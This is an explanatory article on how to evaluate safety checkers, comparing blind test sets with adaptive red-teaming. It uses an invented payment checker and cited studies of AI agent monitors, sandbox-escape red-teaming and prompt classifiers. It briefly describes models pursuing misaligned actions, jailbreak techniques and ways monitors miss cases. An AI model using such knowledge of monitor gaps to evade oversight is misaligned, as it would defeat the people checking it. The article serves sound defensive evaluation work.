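# Blind test sets and adversarial red-teaming: what each can establish about a safety checker

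## What a safety checker is and the two ways of testing one

A safety checker is a program, model or procedure that approves or refuses an item according to a safety rule. The item may be a question someone types into a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or an action an automated system proposes to take. In airport baggage screening, for example, an operator checks the scan of each bag against the airport's published list of banned items and lets the bag through or stops it.

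The airport can find out how well this works in two ways. It can ask people who have read only the published list to pack a few hundred bags with items from it, then count how many get through. Or it can hire people who know how scanners work and tell them to get a knife aboard any way they can.

A checker's specification is the written statement of what it must refuse and what it must approve. A forbidden case is an item that the checker must refuse under that specification. Approving a forbidden case is a miss (some papers write "false accept"), and refusing a permitted item is a false alarm. Both errors are relative to the specification. If the airport forgot to put a dangerous object on its list, the list is defective, but approving that object won't count as a miss when the operators are tested against the list.

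Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theory of checkers that stand between an AI system and its tools, writes the two error rates as conditional probabilities. Let π be 1 if an item breaks the rule and 0 if it does not, and let π̂ be 1 if the checker flags the item and 0 if it lets it pass. Then

- miss rate: β = P(π̂ = 0 | π = 1)
- false-alarm rate: α = P(π̂ = 1 | π = 0)

The miss rate is a share of the forbidden items only, so adding harmless bags to the test does not lower it. Most checkers that rely on judgement compute a score and refuse whatever scores above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A checker that refuses everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless. Ray points out that a checker can satisfy a statistical guarantee against misses in this way, which is a good reason to distrust any miss rate reported without a false-alarm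 rate.

### A checker for AI agents

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a checker that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, runs over its own AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for instance to run code. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. These examine the agent's tool actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, and OpenAI expects the staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the checker uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored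 models.

The checker here consists of the detectors, the investigators, the people on call and the 30-minute rule, so testing the detectors alone tests only one part of it. It also differs from a baggage scanner in its timing. Ray's theory concerns gates that allow or block an action before it takes effect, whereas OpenAI's monitor mostly determines whether an activity may continue, and by then the agent may already have done something irreversible.

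Claims about such checkers have started to appear in formal arguments about whether work on a model may go ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI treats safety cases as something to build towards, and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI models as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

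The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists, among the guidelines in the September post, a live monitoring system with high recall and repeated red-teaming of the sandboxes, the closed computing environments in which agents train. Recall is the share of forbidden cases that a checker catches, or 1 − β, so "high recall" is a claim about the miss rate, β. A report that attackers failed to get out of a sandbox describes the outcome of a search for escapes. There is no obvious way to combine these two kinds of evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates the question of how much weight a single piece of evidence can carry from the question of whether several pieces together justify deployment. The first question has to be answered before the second.

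### The two tests

A blind test set consists of cases written by people who have read the specification but have not seen the checker's code or its earlier results. The checker's builders must not have used any of these cases in building it. Writers who know the code will drift, perhaps without meaning to, towards cases that the checker handles well or badly, and the score will then reflect their knowledge as much as the checker's quality. Writers who have seen earlier results can do the same without seeing the code. If the builders have already corrected the checker on a case, its success on that case shows only that the correction worked. More generally, Kaur requires that passing any safety evaluation be evidence of an underlying property and not of having learned to pass.

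Many useful tests are not blind in this sense. In a post on models that work for long stretches, OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause an agent's session and ask the user to look more closely. The user can resume the work if the monitor was wrong. To evaluate the monitor, the company replayed a small set of past situations in which a model had pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. But the company knew about these incidents before it ran the new safeguards on them, and a good result on known incidents is weak evidence about incidents that nobody has seen yet.

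A clean run is a test in which the testers find no misses. The checker may still have some.

A red team is a group of people or programs that search for misses on purpose. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes red-teaming of chatbots, in which researchers try to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use red-teaming alongside automated tests. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also uses models as attackers. It continuously assigns teams of its strongest models to try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems, escape security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from.

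A campaign is one complete attempt by a red team, from a fresh start to a stated stopping point. A campaign that finds nothing may mean that the checker is good or that the red team is poor. Testers can get some idea of which is true by giving the team a copy of the checker with a known defect, called a planted fault, and seeing whether the team finds it.

How much a red team can do depends heavily on its access, meaning what it is allowed to see and do. Each level of access in the table includes everything in the rows above it.

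| Attacker's access | What the attacker may see and do | What the attacker can learn about the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Read the written rule | Which items are forbidden, but nothing about how the checker recognises them |
| Submission | Send items to the checker without seeing its verdicts | Nothing further, though the attacker now has many tries |
| Verdicts | See whether the checker approved or refused each item | Which items pass, and so how to change the next one |
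| Code or weights | Read the program, or the numbers that determine a model's behaviour | In principle every miss there is, by studying a copy and submitting nothing |

Security researchers often call the verdict level "black-box" access and the last level "white-box". In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack for a particular checker and changes it in response to the checker's verdicts, so they need at least verdict-level access. This access is easier to get than it sounds, because an agent whose session stops after a certain action has, in effect, seen a verdict. The number of submissions also matters, since an attacker with ten million tries has far more opportunity than one with the same access and only ten.

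People who write a blind test set have the same access as an attacker who has read only the specification, but they have a different goal. They try to cover the cases the specification describes, and a refusal is as useful to them as a miss. The attacker wants a miss and will drop any line of cases that isn't producing one.

### Why every rate has a population

Each version of a checker has a miss set, which is the set of forbidden cases it would approve. Normally nobody has a list of these cases, and any change to the checker may change the set. A miss rate measures how often cases from some source fall into the miss set, so it depends on the source as well as the checker.

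Suppose a scanner detects every steel knife and no ceramic ones. It will miss 1% of smuggled knives at an airport where one in a hundred is ceramic, and 20% where one in five is. The same scanner has different miss rates because the population, meaning the cases the rate describes and how often each occurs, is different. In Ray's definitions, P is the population, and the error rates are defined only under a stated distribution of actions and the histories that led up to them. Kaur makes a similar point about tests of AI models. Test results depend on the model, the procedure for drawing out failures, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who might attack and how) and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the measured rate even if the model stays the same.

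OpenAI's monitor offers a real example of a rate with a fairly clear population. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company tunes the first layer to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms, and also sends reviewers a random 5% of the activity that this layer lets through. Multiplying the bad activity they find in that sample by twenty gives an estimate of how much the first layer missed. The population is the traffic that passes through the layer, in its real proportions, which is what one would want for judging day-to-day operation. However, the sample doesn't cover frontier reinforcement learning runs or the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because they skip the first layer. The estimate also counts only what the later reviewers recognise, so it will be too low if they share a blind spot with the first layer.

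A checker can also change the population of actions it judges. After a refusal, an agent may propose something else, perhaps something it would never have proposed otherwise. Ray shows that in such cases, error rates measured on activity recorded with no checker in force need not predict how the checker will perform once it can block actions.

A rate also needs a trial unit, which is whatever counts as one independent test. For a fixed list of prompts, Kaur counts each prompt; for an adaptive red team, the unit is the whole campaign, because the thousand submissions within it build on each other. Similarly, forty cases in a blind test set that differ only in the names used are not forty independent tests.

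### The payment checker

For example, an invented company pays its bills automatically, under a rule that no account outside an approved list may receive more than £1,000 in one day. A case is one day's list of payments, which the checker approves or refuses as a whole.

A list with a single payment of £1,400 to an unapproved account is a forbidden case. So is a list with three payments of £400 to the same unapproved account, since the total is £1,200. A list that sends exactly £1,000 to an unapproved account is permitted, and so is one that sends £50,000 to an approved account.

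The rule resembles one of Ray's examples, an assistant that may send emails and transfer money, with a cap on what any recipient can get in a day. Ray's checker has to decide on each transfer as it arrives, so it must keep a record of what has already gone to that recipient and use a trusted clock to tell which day it is. The invented checker receives the whole day's payments at once, so it needs no memory. In both examples, anyone can settle whether a case is forbidden by adding up the payments and looking at the list, so any miss by the payment checker is clearly an error and not a matter of interpretation. Ray contrasts his example with a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, where someone or something has to judge what counts as personal.

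Writers who know only the rule now produce 300 forbidden cases. The checker refuses all 300, a clean run with an observed miss rate of zero.

The true miss rate may still be above zero, because a checker with a small miss rate could easily refuse 300 cases in a row. The highest miss rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence, called the bound, can be calculated. The result also doesn't measure false alarms, because a checker that refused every list would have done equally well. To measure them, the writers would have to add permitted cases. The result applies only to the kind of lists these writers produce when they read the rule and try to break it on paper. Forbidden lists in the company's real traffic might look different if most of them come from typing errors, and a thief's lists might differ from both.

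The 300 refusals cannot establish that the miss set is empty, though a single miss would be enough to rule that out. Kaur puts this in terms of odds. If a test reports a failure that did not happen with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can fail by 1/ε, which is a factor of 100 when ε is 1%. When failures are rare, a clean run barely changes those odds, however many prompts it contained. For the payment checker, ε is close to zero because anyone can check the sums.

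If the company's finance director wants to know how often the checker will miss a certain kind of forbidden list, such as those with typing errors, she needs a blind test containing lists of that kind. If she is worried about an employee who has a copy of the code and a reason to steal, she needs to know whether a capable opponent can find a miss, so she has to have someone try.

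## Writing a blind test set from the specification

Before anyone writes a case for the finance director, the company has to settle exactly what it is testing. It records the exact version of the payment checker, including its settings and its copy of the approved list, and computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the files that changes if anyone edits them. If the digest doesn't match on test day, the result applies to a different checker. The main decision is how much to freeze. With OpenAI's agent monitor, freezing only the detectors would still allow the investigators and the on-call staff to change. If a model runs on an outside supplier's servers, the testers have no files to fingerprint, but they can send it the same few harmless items before and after the test and check whether its scores have changed.

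The company then chooses the writers and decides what they may see. They need the specification and an explanation of any trade terms in it. Whether to show them sample cases is a harder choice, because samples make the format clear but invite imitation. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) studied checkers that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task properly. For some of their tests, they had five language models write defective work, showed each model only the task's stated purpose, and kept a digest of what it had seen. It's harder to control what human writers know, because someone who works near the builders has probably heard about recent bugs. If a case depends on something that isn't in the specification, such as an internal limit in the code, its writer may know too much about the checker.

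The payment rule is a single sentence that contains more than one condition. Writers who treat it as a single condition will mostly write test cases like a £1,400 payment to a stranger. Dividing the rule into clauses makes them think about each condition separately.

| Clause | A forbidden list | A permitted list close to it |
|---|---|---|
| "outside an approved list" | £1,400 to an account one digit away from an approved one | £1,400 to the approved account |
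| "receive" (a total) | Three payments of £400 to one unapproved account | £400 to each of three unapproved accounts |
| "more than £1,000" | £1,000.01 to an unapproved account | Exactly £1,000 to that account |

The writers can't write cases that test the words "in one day", because each case is already one day's list. The test will therefore not detect whether the company's software files a payment under the wrong day. Deciding how finely to divide a rule takes judgement. If the writers divide it too coarsely, many near-identical cases end up under one heading, and if they divide it too finely, people can't agree which heading a case belongs under.

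The writers now produce 100 forbidden lists for each row, which makes the 300 in the company's test. Equal quotas ensure that every clause is tested, whereas people writing whatever came to mind would mostly cover the obvious ones. But the quotas also mean that the overall score doesn't reflect the mix of cases in real life. The writers should also produce permitted lists like those in the last column, since these are most likely to reveal false alarms. If a writer starts producing lists that differ only in the names, they have run out of ideas.

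Someone other than the writer then decides, from the specification alone, whether each case is forbidden. For the payment rule, this takes only arithmetic. For a rule about "personal information", two people should label the cases separately. Before the run, the company should decide whether to drop the cases they disagree about or ask the specification's owner to rule on them. Afterwards, people will be tempted to settle disputed misses in the checker's favour, so labels that change after the run are a warning sign. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the extreme version, in which a tester discards every case the checker approves, on the grounds that it can't really have been defective. That tester will measure a miss rate of zero for any checker.

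A custodian from outside the team building the checker seals the set by storing it, with its digest, where that team cannot read it. If the checker runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier must also be trusted with the set, because it receives every case during the test. If the checker does much better on the sealed cases than on new cases by the same writers, the set may have leaked.

Finally, the custodian runs the set once. The company must decide beforehand how to score crashes and time-outs, and it makes sense to score them by their effect in the live system. For example, if a time-out lets payments go ahead, it counts as an approval. A log with several runs but only one reported score is evidence that someone picked the best. If there are misses, the builders may study and fix them, but the set is then development material and the repaired checker needs a new blind set.

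### What readers of the same text overlook

A blind test set is a sample of the cases people think of when they read the specification. The checker's builders read the same specification, so the test is weakest where its writers and the builders overlook the same cases.

The best-known evidence that this happens comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification, for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200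 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those, eight did. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities failed on the same inputs.

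One of the shared faults was in determining whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student left out one of these two cases. Knight and Leveson blame a poor grasp of geometry rather than the specification, which had already been used in an earlier experiment and corrected. A student who forgot the case while programming would presumably have forgotten it while writing tests too, although the experiment did not ask anyone to write tests.

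Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Shape of Code reports that replications also found shared faults, in varying proportions.

One explanation that Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters for a blind test. Let θ be the chance that a reader overlooks a given kind of forbidden case. If the builder and the writer never talk to each other, the chance that both overlook it is θ², and across all kinds

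average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose there are ten kinds, and readers overlook nine of them 2% of the time and the tenth 82% of the time, for an average of 10%. The chance that the builder and the writer both overlook a kind, averaged over the ten, is (9 × 0.02² + 0.82²) / 10, or about 6.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth kind. Squaring the 10% average would give only 1%. With five writers, at least one will almost certainly cover each of the other nine kinds, but there is still a 37% chance (0.82⁵) that all five overlook the tenth.

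Language models can write test cases much more cheaply than people, but different models can share blind spots. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those then made no mistakes on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The same mistakes appeared across vendors and languages, mostly in two of the specification's fifteen launch conditions. Ron and colleagues attributed much of this to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. However, clearer wording might not have prevented the most common mistake, which was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked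 for the smallest circle that contains them.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes when answering questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard's data and 42% on another's, and that more accurate models agreed more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three vendors, compared with a usual range of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This is a reason to include people among the writers, even if models are cheaper.

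More writers are still worth having. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which answered a legal question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The last figure is the relevant one for a test set, because only one writer needs to think of a case. It probably overstates what the models know, since some right answers to multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses.

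### Cases from real use

Test cases can instead be taken from the company's records. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed testing software according to an operational profile, which describes how people will use the software by listing every operation and its probability. Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone service in which answered voice calls to customers without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17% and fax calls 15%. Testers who draw cases in these proportions measure how often the system fails in actual use.

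For the payment checker, sampling real lists from a log would produce lists that no reader of the rule would think of writing, with misspelt payees, duplicate invoices and hundreds of payments. But forbidden lists are rare. If one real list in 2,000 breaks the rule, the company needs about 600,000 lists to find 300 forbidden ones. It must also find them without using the checker, because the lists the checker refused include none of the forbidden lists it missed. Another limitation is that a log contains only what people have already tried.

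So logs are the better source of test cases for the finance director's question about typing errors, and writers are better for clauses that nobody has broken yet. A company that uses both should report the two scores separately, because an average wouldn't show how the checker performs on either kind of case.

### Holding out whole sources

Many developers use existing datasets rather than commission new cases. They set aside a random part of each dataset for testing and train the checker on the rest. The test cases are not in the training data, but they come from the same sources.

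In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Fomin (2026) measured what difference this makes. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. Using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, he compared random splits with holding out one whole dataset at a time.

His main measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of malicious prompts caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The AUC was 0.996 with ordinary splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the ordinary method inflated it by 8.4 points. In the held-out test, the classifier ranked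 88 of every 1,000 malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4 under ordinary splits. For three other models the inflation ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

A working checker needs a threshold, and AUC does not depend on one, so accuracy at a fixed threshold is closer to what a user would experience. On six datasets that came with their own test portions, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points lower when the classifier was trained without that dataset. These gaps are approximate because the two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset. The classifier trained without HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, missed 57% of them.

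A likely reason is that eleven of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could get the right answer by recognising the source. Fomin found that a separate classifier could name the source 96.6% of the time. But when he removed the 14 features he identified as shortcuts, the AUC hardly changed, so he doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Either way, a blind test set should come from writers who did not supply the training examples, and the same people should write the permitted and the forbidden cases. If the forbidden payment lists came from writers who tend to use round numbers and the permitted ones came from company records, a checker that learns from examples could score well by checking whether the amounts are round.

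### How a test set stops being blind

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker that allows, warns about, blocks or refers for review each action an AI agent proposes to take on a computer. Yang froze a version of its rules, then assembled 630 scenarios to test it. When a scenario revealed a missing rule, he added the rule and kept the scenario in the evaluation. The paper gives the repaired checker's accuracy on these scenarios as 96.7%, and as 95.4% in its comparison with other checkers.

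Yang discloses all of this and says that the result is not "zero-shot", meaning that this was not the checker's first run on the cases. The figure still shows that the repairs worked and did not break much else. The blind result would have been the frozen rules' score on their first run. Accuracy also counts misses and false alarms together. In the comparison, the checker let through 6.4% of the actions it should have blocked, some of them with a warning.

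The same paper has a smaller example of a checker fitting the habits of the people who write its tests. Four optional rules match made-up web addresses such as "evil.com", which test writers like to use and real attackers presumably don't. On a separate set of 300 scenarios, these rules raised accuracy from 95.0% to 97.0%. Yang leaves them out of the version meant for actual use and treats 95.0% as the main result.

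A test set can understate a checker's miss rate once it has guided repairs to that checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work to guide repairs to their checkers. The repaired checkers approved none of the 209, which gave an upper bound of 1.8% on the miss rate. When the researchers froze the checkers and damaged the work in new ways, the miss rate was 23.3%.

They took more care than most to keep the test set blind. An automatic test stops their software from building if the program that generates the damaged work reads a checker's code or runs other programs. They concede that knowledge of the checkers can still influence the generator, for example because the same people wrote both and invented some kinds of damage while fixing the checkers. Restricting file access is still worthwhile, but a test set that has already guided repairs needs replacing, however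 well the files were guarded.

### Planting faults to test the test set

Engineers can use planted faults to evaluate both test sets and red teams. To evaluate a test set, an engineer puts a different fault into each of several copies of the checker and sees whether the set detects it. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this with their own software tests. They replaced the function that registers an agent's tools with one that does nothing, and three security tests still passed.

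The company should test the faulty copies of the checker after the official run. A copy with one small fault gives nearly the same verdicts as the original, so testing the copies first would amount to running the checker on the sealed set many times in advance.

Suppose the engineer makes 20 faulty copies of the payment checker. The original refused all 300 forbidden lists, so the set catches a fault if the copy approves at least one of them. It catches 14. The engineer then looks at the six survivors:

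- One copy adds up the payments in a different order, which never changes the total. No list could reveal this, so it says nothing about the set.
- Two copies are too strict. One refuses exactly £1,000 to an unapproved account, and the other refuses any payment above £40,000, even to an approved account. They cause only false alarms, and a set of forbidden lists cannot detect those.
- Three copies do approve forbidden lists. One reads only the first 50 payments. Another treats an account number with spaces and the same number without them as two accounts. The third adds up payments to the same account only if they are next to each other on the list.

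The set caught 14 of the 17 faults that could have caused a miss, or 82%, and it has at least three gaps. Nobody wrote a list with a breach after the fiftieth payment, one that split a breach between two spellings of an account number, or one that put other payments between the three £400 payments. All three gaps concern the layout of the list, which the rule doesn't cover, so people working from the rule are likely to overlook them. Another 300 lists from the same writers would probably leave the same gaps. The real checker may not have any of these faults, but the run would have been just as clean if it did.

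If the company gives the writers the three survivors and asks for matching cases, those cases will come from someone who has read the code. The company can instead ask new writers for lists with more varied layouts, without saying why, or report the gaps next to the result.

The 82% figure may not hold for real faults, because the engineer can plant only faults that he or she thinks of, and the real ones have already survived the builders' own tests. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, every fault they describe had got past 200 acceptance tests, and the forgotten straight-line case made one program fail on 37 inputs in a million.

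## Computing what a clean blind run proves

The payment checker refused all 300 forbidden lists. Suppose its true miss rate is p, and each list is an independent random draw from one population. The checker then refuses any one list with probability 1 − p, and all 300 with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p were 5%, a clean run would happen about twice in ten million tries, so this result all but rules out 5%. If p were 0.1%, a clean run would happen 74% of the time, so the result is hardly any evidence against 0.1%.

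The bound lies in between, at the miss rate for which a clean run would have a chance of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, 0.05^(1/300) is 0.99006, so the bound is 0.99%. The 5% is a convention. A company that wanted 99% confidence would use 0.01 instead of 0.05 and get a bound of 1.52%.

When p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, where ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 300 cases it gives 1%, slightly above the exact figure. By the exact equation, a bound below 1% requires 299 clean cases, and a bound below 0.1% requires 2,995.

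If the checker had missed one list, the company would look for the miss rate at which the chance of one miss or none is 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300 × p × (1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05

The solution is 1.57%, although the observed rate would be only 0.33%. The company would presumably repair the fault, and might then want to go back to 0.99% because the checker now refuses all 300 lists. But a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount. The only way they see to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

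### What the 95% refers to

A bound of 0.99% at 95% confidence means that if a checker's miss rate is 0.99% or more, at least 95% of such runs will contain a miss. Testers who use this method will therefore rarely quote a bound that is too low. The 95% is not the probability that a particular checker's miss rate is below 0.99%.

We can say how probable a miss rate is after the test only if we say how probable it was before. Someone who started out thinking every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would be 95% sure after the clean run that the rate is below 0.99%, so here the two readings give almost the same number. But that starting belief would be strange for a checker that has already passed its builders' own tests, or if the previous three versions had all turned out to be full of faults.

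The method's 5% error rate applies to all the runs a tester carries out, not just the published ones. Suppose a supplier has 20 versions of a checker, each with a miss rate of 1%, and tests each on a fresh set of 300 cases. Each version has a 4.9% chance of a clean run, so the supplier should expect about one clean run. If it sells that version and reports "0 misses in 300", the report is true, but readers can't rely on the bound computed from it.

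### Handwritten cases as a random sample

The payment checker is an ordinary program that always gives the same verdict on the same list. If the company reran the 300 lists, even a thousand times, it would get the same 300 refusals and the bound would not fall. So it may seem odd to talk about chance.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) addresses this difficulty for the software that flies aircraft. Software doesn't wear out, so a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, and it fails when it receives one it handles wrongly. For the payment checker, similarly, the randomness comes from which lists ended up in the test. The 0.99% applies to lists that could have been in the set but weren't.

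A checker built on a language model may give different verdicts on the same case, which adds a second source of chance. Testers can measure this variation by running each case several times, but the repeated runs provide no evidence about cases they haven't tried.

Nobody drew the 300 lists at random. At best, they are a sample of what the same writers would have produced if they had kept writing under the same instructions. Even this is generous, because people try not to repeat what they have already written. They probably start with the obvious cases, so their next 300 lists would be odder, and the checker might miss more of them.

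Because the quotas are equal, the 0.99% bound applies to a population in which each clause supplies a third of the cases. Each clause has only 100 lists, so the bound for any one clause is 2.95%. The finance director therefore can't conclude from this run that the checker misses fewer than 1% of split payments.

Forbidden lists drawn at random from the company's records would fit the formula much better.

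### Cases that resemble each other

Suppose the writers thought of only 30 scenarios and wrote 10 variants of each, with different payees and slightly different amounts. If the checker always treats the variants of a scenario alike, the company has really run 30 tests. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, nearly ten times the original figure.

The checker's results on variants of the same scenario will usually agree more often than its results on unrelated cases, but they won't always agree. The beta-binomial model describes this by giving each scenario its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1) with average p. A correlation ρ measures how much the miss rates differ between scenarios. At ρ = 0 all scenarios have the same miss rate, and at ρ = 1 the checker misses either every variant of a scenario or none.

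With ρ = 0.1, the probability that the checker refuses all ten variants of one scenario is

(1 − 9p/9) × (1 − 9p/10) × (1 − 9p/11) × … × (1 − 9p/18)

The 9 in the numerators is (1 − ρ)/ρ. If p is small, the product is close to 1 − 9p × (1/9 + 1/10 + … + 1/18), or about 1 − 7p. Ten independent cases would give about 1 − 10p. The ten variants therefore provide about as much evidence as seven independent cases, and the whole set provides about as much as 210. The rule of three gives 3/210, or 1.43%. Setting the full product, raised to the 30th power, equal to 0.05 gives 1.42%.

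| Correlation within a scenario | Independent cases that ten variants are worth | Bound for the 300 lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | about 7 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | about 3 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 9.5% |

A common shortcut is to divide the number of cases by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario. Here the design effect is 1.9, which leaves 158 cases and a bound of 1.9%. Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic because the design effect describes the variance of the results, not the chance of zero misses. She prefers the beta-binomial model. In this example the shortcut errs on the cautious side.

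The company can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, since all 300 verdicts are the same. It could get some idea by testing the copies of the checker with planted faults. If a copy that misses one variant of a scenario usually misses all ten, the set provides about as much evidence as a number of independent cases closer to 30 than 300. For variants that differ only in the payees' names, 9.5% is probably about right, because the names don't affect the sum.

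The choice of unit greatly changes a figure from *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026). BioFirewall checks plans for editing the human genome, including plans drawn up by AI agents, and allows them, flags them for review or refuses them. To measure false alarms, Ali and colleagues gave it 288 legitimate plans. It refused none, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.03% on the refusal rate if the plans are independent. But all 288 came from three templates: 280 plans were to disable a single gene and differed only in the gene's name, seven differed only in the length of DNA to be deleted, and one was a mouse disease model. If each template counts as one unit, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63.2%.

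Ali and colleagues report both figures and say that the effective number of units is closer to 3 than to 288. The 63.2% may be too pessimistic because one of BioFirewall's checks looks up the gene, so changing the gene could change the verdict. However, the gene names came from the table that this check uses, so the plans don't show what happens with a gene outside it. The 1.03% is just above a ceiling of 1%. Eleven more gene names would have brought it under the ceiling without adding much information.

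Much larger runs can have the same problem. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, tests a system called enclawed-oss, which checks what an AI agent sends and does. For each of four kinds of failure, a program generated 10,000 harmless samples and 10,000 harmful ones, and the system judged all of them correctly. Metere gives an upper bound of 0.038% on the false-alarm rate for each kind. (This comes from a different formula, the Wilson interval. The exact one-sided bound is 0.030%.)

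But the samples came from templates with only "hundreds" of variants for each kind of failure. If there were 300 variants and the system always treated copies of a variant alike, the bound would be back at 1%. The harmful samples were also built from the patterns that the system looks for, so catching all of them shows little more than that the detectors work as designed. Metere acknowledges this and calls the result a claim about coverage, not generalisation. Running a million samples of each kind would lower the bound calculated from the sample count about a hundredfold, even if the templates stayed the same.

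The same experiment shows another way independence can fail. A second version of the system added a monitor for unusual behaviour and refused between 8,472 and 10,000 of the 10,000 harmless samples of each kind. The test program was sending about 250 samples a second, and the monitor treats 60 a minute as suspicious. The verdict on a sample depended on how many others had come just before it, so the samples were not independent trials.

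The safest course is to choose the unit before the run and to use the coarser one when in doubt. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, does this when counting false admissions, where the procedure accepts a signal that isn't real. It found none in 20 components, which puts an upper bound of 13.9% on the false admission rate, below the 20% limit set in advance. Splitting the components by operating condition gave 0 in 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive only.

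Some published results don't let the reader choose whether to count by prompt or by response. Kaur discusses the 2023 model card for Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. For four prompts, the model produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is therefore 4 in 328, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response matters more to users, because responses are what they receive. But readers can't calculate it, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

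### How much a clean run should change one's mind

In her July 2026 preprint, Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, a security firm's laboratory, considers how far a clean run should shift someone's opinion about the checker. This question is separate from the bound. The mathematics is simple enough to check by hand.

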